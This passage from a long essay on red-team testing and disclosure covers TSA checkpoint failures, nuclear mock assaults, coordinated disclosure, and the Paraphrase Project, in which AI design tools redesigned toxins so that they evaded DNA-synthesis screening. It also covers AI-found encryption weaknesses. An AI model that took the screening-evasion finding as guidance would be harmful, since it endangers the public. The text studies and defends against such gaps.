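The repairs were also incomplete. International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* cites an ABC source who put the failure rate at around 80% when the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reports that the inspector general again found problems with both the equipment and the officers' work. If the two sets of tests were equally hard, screeners went from catching about one item in 20 to about one in five, a real improvement but a small one for two years of work after a national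 scandal. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were equally hard, because the scenarios and the number of tests are secret.

### Nine weaknesses without a repair

In *Aviation Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what TSA did with its own findings. GAO auditors watched 26 covert tests at five airports and analysed the results of about 15,600. Two TSA offices, Inspection and Security Operations, were running tests at the time. Inspection used the agency's risk assessments to choose what to test. Security Operations relied largely on its managers' judgement, which gave less assurance that it was testing against the most likely threats.

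Security Operations had testers from headquarters run some tests and airport staff run others. At checkpoints, airport staff consistently reported higher detection rates than headquarters testers did, and the gap was larger than TSA's standard for reliable data allowed. GAO's auditors saw likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, which could have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said officers often recognised a test because staff reused the same bag.

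TSA had been sending the airports' flattering figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. At airports, the people with a stake in the outcome got better results. The NRC has not yet published the same comparison for nuclear plants.

Inspection's tests were more rigorous. Its teams picked airports at random, told the local security director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. But by September 2018, TSA's new process for fixing system-wide problems had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses Inspection had submitted to it since 2015. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the online summary of the report, adds that officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

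An airport might have improved a procedure while its case was still "not formally resolved." But TSA had set no deadlines and no procedure for following up on late repairs, so even its leaders could not easily have known whether this had happened.

Congress had this information before the public did. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Newly Declassified Report Documents TSA's Failure to Address Security Risks* (2019) says that members received the classified version in December 2018, pressed TSA to declassify what it could, and held a classified briefing in January. The public version came out on April 4. It omitted all detection rates, the weaknesses themselves and the names of the airports the auditors visited, but it still showed that the tests had flaws and that the repairs were not getting done.

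In June GAO told Congress, in testimony also titled *Aviation Security*, that TSA had added time frames to the process, including one for naming the office responsible. All nine weaknesses were still open. TSA also reviewed its testing and concluded that the results from both headquarters and airport staff were too unreliable to describe the country as a whole. It replaced the tests with a new programme in 2020. Publicity, private pressure from Congress and GAO's recommendations all came within six months, so it is unclear which of them caused the changes.

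### A finding restricted to 13 people

On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The rule that they take them off began some years after a passenger tried to blow up an airliner in 2001 with a bomb in his shoes. Noem's department said that better technology and several layers of security would maintain the same standards.

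Covert tests by the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, suggested otherwise. On August 26 Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter", a rare warning of a serious problem, which an agency head must pass to Congress within a week. On September 18 the department restricted the key finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on Cuffari's correspondence, lists them as three members of Congress, two people in the inspector general's office, seven in the department and one in the Executive Office of the President. The list included no TSA leaders, although TSA would have to fix the problem.

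Cuffari asked the department to lift the restriction so that his office could discuss the finding with TSA, but it did not. His office issued the final report, still secret, on November 1, and the law gave the department 90 days to state whether it agreed and what it would do. The deadline passed on January 30, 2026, without a response. Noem testified that the department had carried out every recommendation, but on March 4 Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, "written or oral".

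The restriction may not have kept TSA's leaders uninformed for the whole delay. Ha Nguyen McNeill, the agency's acting head, testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it, according to an April letter in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. So the restriction probably explains the first two months of delay better than the months that followed, when McNeill knew of the finding and accepted it but the inspector general was still waiting for a plan.

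The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public on February 27, and Political Wire's *Kristi Noem Created Security Vulnerabilities at Airports* (2026) summarised the story the same day. The senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department demanded that Cuffari be free to brief its members and that TSA explain whether it had closed the gap, in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security*. The department disputed the criticism. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that officials said they had taken all necessary steps and pointed to more than 1,000 red-team tests. Outsiders can learn very little from the number of tests without the results.

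President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on March 5, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. On April 3 Duckworth became the first lawmaker to call directly for an end to the policy, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. TSA still had not sent its formal response.

Nearly nine months of publicity did not bring back the old rule. On November 18, Mullin defended the policy at a House hearing after a congressman called a classified briefing on it "very concerning", according to Price (2026), in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*. Mullin maintained that the change had never put anyone at risk. TSA may have reduced the danger in some other way that it can't discuss, but if so, the public has to take the department's word for it.

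Both sides can cite this case. Secrecy clearly hindered repair, because it kept the inspector general from working with the people who could act. But the leak revealed roughly where potential attackers should look while, as far as outsiders knew, the weakness was still open, and no repair has been confirmed to have resulted from it.

### When a secrecy label hides embarrassment

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because a failed test is usually both dangerous to reveal and embarrassing. Noem's restriction could have been an honest attempt to protect an unfixed weakness at every checkpoint in the country. In a letter, Duckworth accused her of gambling with security to boost her popularity. An access list that included three members of Congress but no TSA leader is hard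 to explain by security alone, since TSA's leaders plainly had a need to know.

Roth had a similar dispute with TSA in January 2015, when the agency marked passages of his report on computer security at New York's Kennedy airport as Sensitive Security Information. He published the censored version under protest. He argued that similar material had already appeared in public reports, and wrote that he feared officials had used the label to hide criticism. As an inspector general, Roth had read the passages and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so his objection is better evidence of misuse than most outsiders can offer.

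Outsiders have to argue for publication without seeing what has been withheld. In 2012 the department's inspector general found several vulnerabilities in the airport body-scanner programme, which had cost more than $87 million, and released only a summary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, challenged the label restricting the rest of the report, according to its *Classified Report Finds Vulnerabilities in Body Scanner Program* (2012). The group could object to the standard the government had applied, but it couldn't show that any particular passage was harmless.

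In a broader and more reassuring review, the department's inspector general judged the department's handling of classified information to be in good shape overall and found that it had cut the number of its classification guides by 39%. The review also raised the idea of rewarding employees who challenge unnecessary secrecy. Of 100 employees who apply classification labels, 90 thought that rewards might encourage needless challenges. The Federation of American Scientists, in *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape*, calls this fear speculative and regrets that the inspector general did not propose a trial. A trial would cost little, and the share of challenges that succeeded would roughly show how often officials overuse the labels.

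A department with sound procedures overall can still misuse a label in the few cases where a powerful person has something to lose. Repairs are also most likely to stall in those cases.

### Repairs in secret, and published gaps that came back

Nuclear plants provide the best evidence that weaknesses found in secret can get repaired. A plant whose guards lose a mock assault has to correct the weakness under the supervision of NRC inspectors. If secret findings usually lead to repairs, those repairs remove a large share of the danger, and publishing the details would mostly help attackers.

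The evidence is limited because it comes largely from the NRC, and outsiders can't check the individual findings behind its account. Exercises also still expose deficiencies at plants that have been through many of them. According to Lyman, publicity also saved the programme in 1998, when the press revealed that the tests were ending and how often guards had lost. That information is much less useful to an attacker than a description of any one plant's weak point.

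GAO's covert attempts to buy radioactive material are the best evidence for publishing, because GAO published the results each time. The worry is that someone could use such material in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosives. In 2007 GAO reported that investigators posing as a business had obtained a genuine NRC licence within 28 days and could have acquired a dangerous quantity. In 2016 it reported that one of three new attempts had succeeded. In 2022 it reported that investigators had bought material from two suppliers and refused the deliveries for safety reasons.

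The first of these tests comes close to separating the effect of private notice from that of publicity. On June 1, 2007, GAO told the NRC what it had found, and on July 12 it described the test in public. Between those dates, the NRC suspended the licensing programme and issued stricter guidance on screening applicants, so telling the agency privately was enough to start the repair. But the NRC knew that a congressional hearing was coming, and an agency that expects publicity may behave quite differently from one that expects permanent silence.

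Later events were less encouraging. In 2016 GAO recommended closer checks on purchases of smaller but still dangerous quantities. The NRC's commissioners did not approve work on a rule until December 2021, and the rule was still unfinished in July 2022, when GAO published its successful purchases, six years after the weakness became public. Publicity has little effect on an agency that has considered a criticism and disagrees with it, and the NRC had doubted that the extra checks were worth their cost.

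Three tests with a handful of attempts can't show whether the controls got better or worse overall, particularly because the tests covered different steps between applying for a licence and receiving a delivery. They do show that a published weakness is not always repaired soon.

### What publicity adds to telling the right people

Arguments for publication often compare it with total silence, but an owner who keeps a finding from the public can still tell the agency responsible, its superiors, an independent inspector and a committee of Congress. What matters is how much faster repairs come when the public knows too. The main cases look like this:

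| Case | Who knew privately | What happened before publicity | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport failures, 2015 | TSA, from its own tests; then the Secretary of Homeland Security | Failures continued; the secretary then ordered changes | New leader, retraining, one practice ended; about 80% failure in 2017 |
| TSA's nine weaknesses | TSA; Congress from December 2018 | None formally resolved by September 2018 | Time frames added; none closed by June 2019 |
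| Shoes-on finding | 13 people; TSA's acting head from November 2025 | No formal response | No response by April 2026; policy still in force in November |
| Radioactive-material licences, 2007 | NRC, for six weeks | Licensing suspended, guidance tightened | Another attempt succeeded by 2016 |
| Checks on smaller purchases | NRC | Not known | Rule unfinished six years after publication |
| Mock assaults on nuclear plants | The plant and the NRC | Temporary protection, then permanent correction | Details remain secret |

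The cases with the quickest repairs were publicized, but in each of them someone with power over the outcome also wanted the repair. The NRC can order a plant to act and send inspectors back to check. In 2007 it was repairing its own programme, which it agreed was broken. GAO and the inspector general can only make recommendations, and when TSA or its parent department does nothing, they can do little except turn to Congress and the press.

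Publicity may therefore matter most where nobody can enforce a repair, which would explain why it looks more important at airports than at reactors. Six cases are far too few to establish this, but if it is true, a government could get much of the benefit of openness by giving an independent body the power to set repair deadlines. Secrecy would then be most dangerous where an agency tests itself and answers to nobody outside. The NRC's plan to let plants run their own exercises, without outcome labels, moves nuclear security some way toward that arrangement.

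Better data could settle much of the argument. For each flaw, an agency would have to record when the red team found it, when the people who could repair it learned of it, when an outside overseer learned of it, and what the public learned and when. It would also record when any temporary protection was put in place and when the flaw was permanently repaired. A retest should confirm the repair, because an office can close a file without fixing anything. Flaws that nobody repairs have to stay in the count, or the average repair time will look much too short.

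Even good records would be hard to interpret if they covered only leaks, because journalists hear about the most alarming findings. Officials may hurry to repair these even without publicity, or the repairs may be unusually hard. A fairer comparison would use findings that already have temporary protection, so that a brief public notice carries little risk. The agency could choose at random which findings to list publicly after 90 days and which to keep off the list for two years. The list would give only the type of system and whether the repair is complete. The same officials and overseers would learn of every finding immediately, so any difference in repair times would come from publicity.

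The main obstacle to a trial is the small number of findings. If half of the unlisted weaknesses were repaired within a year, and publicity raised that to 70%, a trial would need about 93 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. TSA's Inspection office submitted nine in about three years. Several agencies would have to agree on what counts as a repair and then pool their records.

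## The case for delayed or restricted release

Some people would set different release terms for different audiences, rather than withhold results from everybody or publish them to everybody. They would immediately tell those who can repair a weakness, tell the public after the repair or after a fixed date, and give the most dangerous material only to vetted people. They hope to keep most of the pressure that publicity puts on owners while giving attackers little that still works.

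### Coordinated disclosure

Software-security researchers developed the standard method, coordinated disclosure, in which those who can repair a weakness are told first and the public only after a repair or a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a public policy of reporting each flaw privately to the software's maker and giving it 90 days to release a repair. If the maker does so, Project Zero waits another 30 days for users to install the repair before publishing the technical details. Otherwise it publishes when the 90 days run out, although a maker that has nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

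Suppose the team reports a flaw on March 1, with a deadline of May 30. If the maker releases a repair on April 20, the team publishes the details on May 20. If the maker ignores the report, the team publishes them on May 30, while customers are still exposed. Because the maker knows this schedule from the first day and cannot veto it, a deadline puts far more pressure on the maker than a promise to publish eventually.

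In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing earlier that it has found a flaw. Within a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, it publicly lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. Other companies that build the flawed software into their own products then know that a fix is coming. Attackers learn which product to examine, a small attention hazard, but they learn nothing else about the flaw.

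A short deadline makes the uncertain rate of rediscovery less important. At 6% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days is 1.5%, and at 40% a year it is 12%. Over the five-year repair considered earlier, the chances were 27% and 92%.

A publication deadline is dangerous when owners miss it. Suppose owners take two years to repair a weakness when they face no deadline. Under a 90-day deadline, most finish on the last day but the rest still take two years, so attackers can read about an open weakness for about 21 months. If others would rediscover weaknesses at a rate of 6% a year, the deadline reduces the average time for which attackers know of an open weakness only if fewer than about 7% of owners are late. At 40% a year, that threshold rises to about 42%. Both thresholds rest on the same simplifying assumptions as the five-year example.

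Software makers seem to manage well enough under disclosure deadlines. Project Zero reported that in 2021 they took 52 days on average to repair the flaws it found, down from about 80 three years earlier, and that only one flaw was not repaired by its deadline. Makers may have been getting faster anyway, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

Airports would have done much worse under a 90-day rule. All nine weaknesses that TSA's inspectors submitted for repair were still open in June 2019, at least eight months after the last was submitted. The rule would have either forced TSA to move much faster or revealed nine open weaknesses to attackers, and nothing in TSA's record makes the first outcome look likely.

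### The Paraphrase Project

The best-documented attempt to use coordinated disclosure outside software concerns the programs that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. In the autumn of 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening programs would miss it. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how he and Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann designed thousands of variants of ricin and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. The variants passed undetected. Because the team worked only on computers, the test revealed a gap in the screening but not how many of the variants would have been poisonous.

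The team then had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening programs, raised the question early on. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours could join the discussion, since secrecy would hide little from them. Beal compared excluding them to putting up a door behind somebody who had already come in. This is a sensible test of how much someone would learn, but not of whether they can be trusted. The team also chose its contacts carefully.

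Those contacts included people in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" for AI and biosecurity, a term from software security. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team organised itself like a computer emergency response team, a group that coordinates repairs after someone finds a serious software flaw.

Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening programs had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that recognised variants of ricin might have missed variants of other proteins, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins, including 62 toxins and ten proteins from viruses. The confidential work lasted ten months. Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the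 weakness and where to get the updated software. The updated programs flagged more of the variants that were most likely to work like the original proteins.

Project Zero's timetable would have suited this case badly, because a repair in the second week would have led to publication about six weeks after the first report, months before most suppliers had heard of the problem. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the team delayed publication until the protections were in place and widely adopted. He does not say how many suppliers had installed the update, and a supplier outside the consortium might not have heard of it. Nearly everything the public knows about the project comes from people who took part in it and have reason to be proud of it.

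### Two years to publish

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair. Wittmann said the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent from a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. A first public version appeared in December 2024, and the journal Science published the final paper on October 2, 2025.

The team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts for advice and got contradictory answers. Some thought nobody should ever share such information because a single misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The team settled on a compromise, but when it submitted the paper, Science's reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. Their request was reasonable, because readers who can't see the data have to trust the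 team about both the weakness and the repair.

The authors decided what to restore by asking what someone could do with each piece of data and whether publishing it would add to what that person could already get. The RAND researchers used a similar method on government maps in 2004. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, said the questions let the team restore a lot of information between the 2024 version and the final paper. She also said that scientists working on protein design had found the argument more convincing than earlier warnings because it came with data. If so, too much caution in earlier papers had made it harder to persuade the people who needed to act.

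The long delay may have done little harm in this case, because suppliers had the patch throughout. A delay would matter more if other researchers needed the finding to develop a repair. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like someone to repeat the study every six months, since the design tools it used are already two years old. Researchers can't keep to that schedule publicly if each study takes two years to publish.

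### Tiered access through IBBIS

Under tiered access, researchers publish a summary of a study but share its sensitive parts only with vetted people under an agreement. Horvitz's team arranged this with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit where Alexanian is technical lead. The restricted material has three tiers, each more useful to an attacker than the one below. The lowest contains the protein sequences, the next adds the screening results for each one, and the highest contains the software that produced them.

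Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. Alexanian said the committee starts by assuming that people should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. It gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply.

The arrangement also covers the distant future, which most secrecy rules neglect. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, modelled on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The European rules for banks, by contrast, don't require anyone to review old reports. However, Microsoft Research mentions no date for IBBIS to review the material,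 so IBBIS may never declassify it, even if the risk subsides.

*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

In July 2026, the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues), in which they put four of the patched programs through a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The team concluded that the programs would probably still flag an order from a determined adversary using today's common design tools. They also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins that is consistent with this conclusion.

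They warn, though, that better design tools could make this kind of screening ineffective, and they want developers to build new methods before that happens. Better tools would also complicate declassification. As attackers' tools improve, the restricted data may lose their value, or become more dangerous because people can do more with them, as happened with the smallpox genome. IBBIS's committee will have to judge which is happening and could easily get this wrong.

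### Who gets in, and who objects

Wittmann and colleagues also placed the data from their follow-up with IBBIS, so the arrangement has lasted beyond one paper. But people who already had the original data wrote the follow-up, so it doesn't show that an outsider can obtain the material and use it to find an error or build a better program, which is the main advantage tiered access is supposed to have over secrecy.

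Figures on requests would help to show this, but neither Microsoft's accounts nor the follow-up gives the number of applications, approvals or refusals. A high approval rate alone would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the committee approves everyone or that only well-qualified people apply. The reasons for refusal, the waiting times and what successful applicants did with the data would be more informative.

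People who favour strict secrecy object that vetting reduces the chance of a leak but doesn't eliminate it, and that each new user increases that chance. Suppose each approved user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the data in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39% with 50 users and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented and may be much too high, but the chance of a leak still rises with the number of users, so a committee can more safely approve many users for the lower tiers than for the software.

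Opponents of restricted release object to the harm caused by keeping people out, especially in an emergency. *Science* has published a broader proposal to restrict some biological data by level of risk. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises that proposal but asks how it would have worked at the start of the outbreak. Restricting the Paraphrase data is easier to justify, because a month's wait for them would set a developer of screening software back by a month, while the same wait for data on a new virus could delay a vaccine.

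Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, supports tiered access to data that could train powerful biological AI models. She considers it an open question whether the restrictions would cover only data on human pathogens or a good deal more. A committee can manage one study's files fairly easily, but applying the same scrutiny to a whole field's data would need far more staff and obstruct far more legitimate work.

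Alexanian herself doubts that computer security offers a settled model to copy. She points out that researchers who tried to report pacemaker flaws responsibly have complained of bad treatment. Researchers who expect to be sued have less reason to report flaws privately, so coordinated disclosure also depends on system owners being willing to accept such reports.

### Sealing a report in advance

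Delay creates a problem of trust, because an owner can soften a report before the public sees it, and a researcher can later claim to have known more than the original report contained. A hash commitment prevents both if the author makes it early enough.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to construct a second file with the same one. Whoever seals a report publishes its fingerprint now and the report later. Anyone can then run the function on the report and check that the result matches the published fingerprint.

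A short report needs extra protection because an attacker could guess its contents. If a million sentences could plausibly describe a plant's weak point, a laptop could fingerprint them all in about a second and find any that matches the published fingerprint. The author can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before computing the fingerprint, and releasing those characters only with the report. With 128 random bits, an attacker who guessed the right sentence would still face about 3.4 × 10^38 possible files.

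A match proves that the report existed in its current form when the fingerprint appeared. It doesn't prove that the report is true or that the weakness is serious. An author could fingerprint a mistaken report, or one that gives a trivial flaw an alarming title. A match also doesn't prove who wrote the report, since anyone holding a copy can fingerprint it.

The author can also cheat by selection, sealing ten contradictory predictions and later opening only the correct one. To prevent this, the author should state at the outset how many reports there are and when each will be opened, so that readers can tell if one is missing. The function must also stay secure until the reports are opened. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older function.

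In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published hash commitments for software flaws that its models had found and that the software's makers had not yet fixed. Readers could not assess the flaws from the hashes, but once a fix is released, they can check whether Anthropic had described the flaw beforehand. Until then, they must trust Anthropic's statements about the number and severity of the flaws.

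Sponsors of physical exercises could use the same technique cheaply. A recorded prediction exposed the spoiled 2003 exercise at Y-12. A manager who publishes the fingerprint of such a prediction before an exercise can't quietly revise the prediction after the guards win. An inspector general could do the same with a finding on the day it goes to an agency, so that Congress could later tell whether anyone had altered it while it was secret.

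### The encryption warnings of December 2026

A much larger case of delayed disclosure became public on December 2, 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

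The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not identify the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

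In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses.

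The approach is reasonable because the replacement already exists, so officials can tell people to install it without explaining what is wrong with the old encryption. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

The rest of the repair involves almost everyone who runs a computer system, and waiting does harm even if nobody can yet use the discovery. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A later repair can't protect messages they have already copied. If a medical record must stay secret for ten years and is sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030, that encryption has to hold until the end of 2040.

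The published timetables don't fully reflect this. Britain still asks for the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. An order that President Trump signed in June gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems, depending on the type of encryption, and until 2035 for everything. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They may be able to move faster than a government, or may want to set an example, but an outsider who sees their hurry will reasonably wonder whether 2030 is soon enough.

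Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research. They do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that rediscovery would be a reason to prefer an early deadline to an indefinite delay.

### Critics of the warnings

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian argues that the partial disclosure has itself caused harm. Officials named no algorithms, and the cryptographers who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Everyone else has had to work from rumours. He fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and take down important systems in the process.

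Other specialists were calmer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people have read too much into the advisories and should treat the change as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Even so, the confusion supports part of Soghoian's complaint. If a warning doesn't specify which algorithms are affected, managers can't tell which systems to upgrade first and waste some of their effort.

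Naming the algorithms would help those managers, but every capable research group would then also know where to look. How much this would help attackers depends on how hard the discovery is to repeat once someone knows it is possible, and only people who have seen the details can judge that.

Who should control release is also disputed. The NSA has reason to want encryption repaired because it protects American secrets, but it also reads foreign secrets, which is easier if encryption stays weak. Soghoian would have the government brief outside cryptographers and let them speak, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, speaking publicly for the government.

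The dispute then spread from the findings to the research itself. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography work. Soghoian, citing a Reuters report, writes that the agency had already stopped the companies' research and wanted a "first look" at future findings. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause. It would be very hard for outsiders to check an agency that controlled both the research and its findings.

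Anthropic had handled another discovery differently only days before. It first gave its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards, to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It then published them on November 30. The outside cryptographers judged the results interesting but no threat to encryption in use. This was the easier case, because publishing a result that breaks nothing is fairly safe. Still, the public could read an independent assessment of these results, while for the secret discoveries it has assurances from agencies and companies instead.

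CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* describes a new group of 21 cryptographers, apparently the same panel, that will advise on responsible disclosure. Such a group could read a confidential finding and tell the public whether the official timetable matches the danger, without describing the attack. It would need access, which the government and the companies can refuse.

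### When delay works

Delayed or restricted release needs a weakness that somebody can repair, few enough repairers to reach in private, and a gatekeeper whom both owners and outsiders have reason to trust. The cases so far differ a good deal:

| Case | Is there a repair? | Who has to make it? | Who decides on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a popular program | Usually, within weeks | One maker, then users through updates | The finder, under a published deadline |
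| DNA-screening software | Yes, though incomplete | A few software makers, then dozens of suppliers | The researchers, then IBBIS |
| Encryption in use | Yes, the new standards | Almost everyone who runs a computer system | The AI companies, in consultation with the US government |
| Gap in a nuclear plant's defences | Usually, with extra guards in the meantime | The plant | The NRC, with no release date |
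| Shoes-on finding at airports | No confirmed repair | TSA | The Department of Homeland Security |

The number of repairers matters because an attacker may need only one that is late. If each repairer independently has a 95% chance of finishing by the deadline, four software makers will all finish on time 81% of the time, but 40 DNA suppliers will do so only 13% of the time. Someone publishing a weakness in DNA screening should therefore count how many suppliers have installed the patch rather than rely on the date it became available.

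Few parties would have to repair a weakness at a nuclear plant, so notifying them privately is easy, and the plant's duty to repair already creates much of the pressure that a publication deadline would. Delayed release could still let outsiders judge how demanding the NRC's exercises are. An old finding may be safe to release once a retest has confirmed the repair and the agency has checked other plants for the same weakness. The agency would need to set a date for considering release, because plants will seldom ask for it.

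The shoes-on finding was also restricted, but the department chose the readers itself and set no date for telling anyone else. An owner that decides who sees the findings about its own system can make a delay permanent while calling it temporary. Project Zero doesn't work for the companies whose software it tests, except Google, so it avoids this problem in most cases.

A disclosure deadline is useless when a weakness cannot be fixed. Publishing after 90 days would help attackers, and withholding the result for longer would be ordinary secrecy. Giving vetted researchers access can still help because more people can then look for a remedy, as other laboratories did when they received samples of the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin. But if they find none, every copy of the result remains dangerous for as long as it exists, and the sponsor's best chance to limit that danger was before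 anyone ran the test.

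## When the exercise itself could endanger the public

Most red-team exercises can do only limited harm. A guard might be shot during a mock assault, or a test on a bank might stop payments for a day. But if a red team made a virus more contagious to test whether existing vaccines could stop it, one mistake could kill people on the other side of the world. Some critics think nobody should run such exercises, however well the sponsor protects the results.

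An exercise can endanger the public by causing an accident, creating harmful knowledge, or leading other governments to mistake a defence programme for a weapons programme.

Accidents happen even in specialised laboratories. *Biodefense cost and consequence* (Goodman, 2004) reports that anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 civilians. Mistakes also happen in defensive research. In 2004 news broke that a Maryland institute had sent live anthrax to researchers in California who were expecting killed bacteria. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, which limited the harm in both cases, but a contagious virus could spread much further.

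Harmful knowledge is harder to contain than a virus, because a laboratory can destroy its samples but cannot make its staff forget what they learned. This information hazard can outlast the exercise by decades.

Outsiders become suspicious because they can judge a laboratory's capabilities more easily than its purpose. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries from developing biological weapons but lets them keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker, 2004) describes a "biological security dilemma", in which a country that studies attacks to defend itself frightens its rivals into doing the same.

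Precautions against one danger can leave another in place or make it worse. Better containment prevents accidents but doesn't stop a scientist from disclosing the result. Secrecy keeps the result from attackers but makes other governments more suspicious, while openness reduces that suspicion but gives attackers the result. A sponsor who takes both attackers and foreign suspicion seriously may have to change the experiment or give it up.

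### People who never agreed to the risk

The guards in a mock assault work for the plant and know about the exercise, and both they and the people who live nearby benefit from better defences. If a modified virus escaped from a laboratory, many of its victims might live in other countries and never have heard of the exercise. They would benefit little from the exercise if the sponsor kept the results secret or reserved any new vaccine for its own citizens.

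Adding up lives hides this difference. Suppose an exercise would, on average, save 1,000 lives in the sponsor's country and cause 900 deaths elsewhere. It would save 100 lives overall, but the people elsewhere could fairly ask why they should bear the risk. Sponsors can't get consent from everyone they might harm, and a rule that required it would also forbid driving. But drivers mostly expose one another to risk, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. The objection to imposing risk without consent is strongest when the people who bear the risk don't share the benefit.

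This split also distorts the sponsor's decision. Suppose an exercise is worth $5 million to its sponsor and carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million, but nearly all of it would fall on other people, so a sponsor who considers only its own gains and losses will go ahead. The managers who put off repairing an airport checkpoint have a similar incentive problem, but it leads to too few repairs rather than too many dangerous tests.

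Supporters of such exercises can reply that nobody consented to the risk of a biological attack either, and that cancelling an exercise that would have led to a vaccine leaves strangers exposed to that risk. This reply is more convincing if the sponsor promises in advance to share the vaccine and lets other countries take part in the decision. Tucker recommends that the United States study biological threats jointly with its allies, mainly to build confidence in the treaty. Joint studies would also give some of the other people at risk a say.

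### Three secret projects

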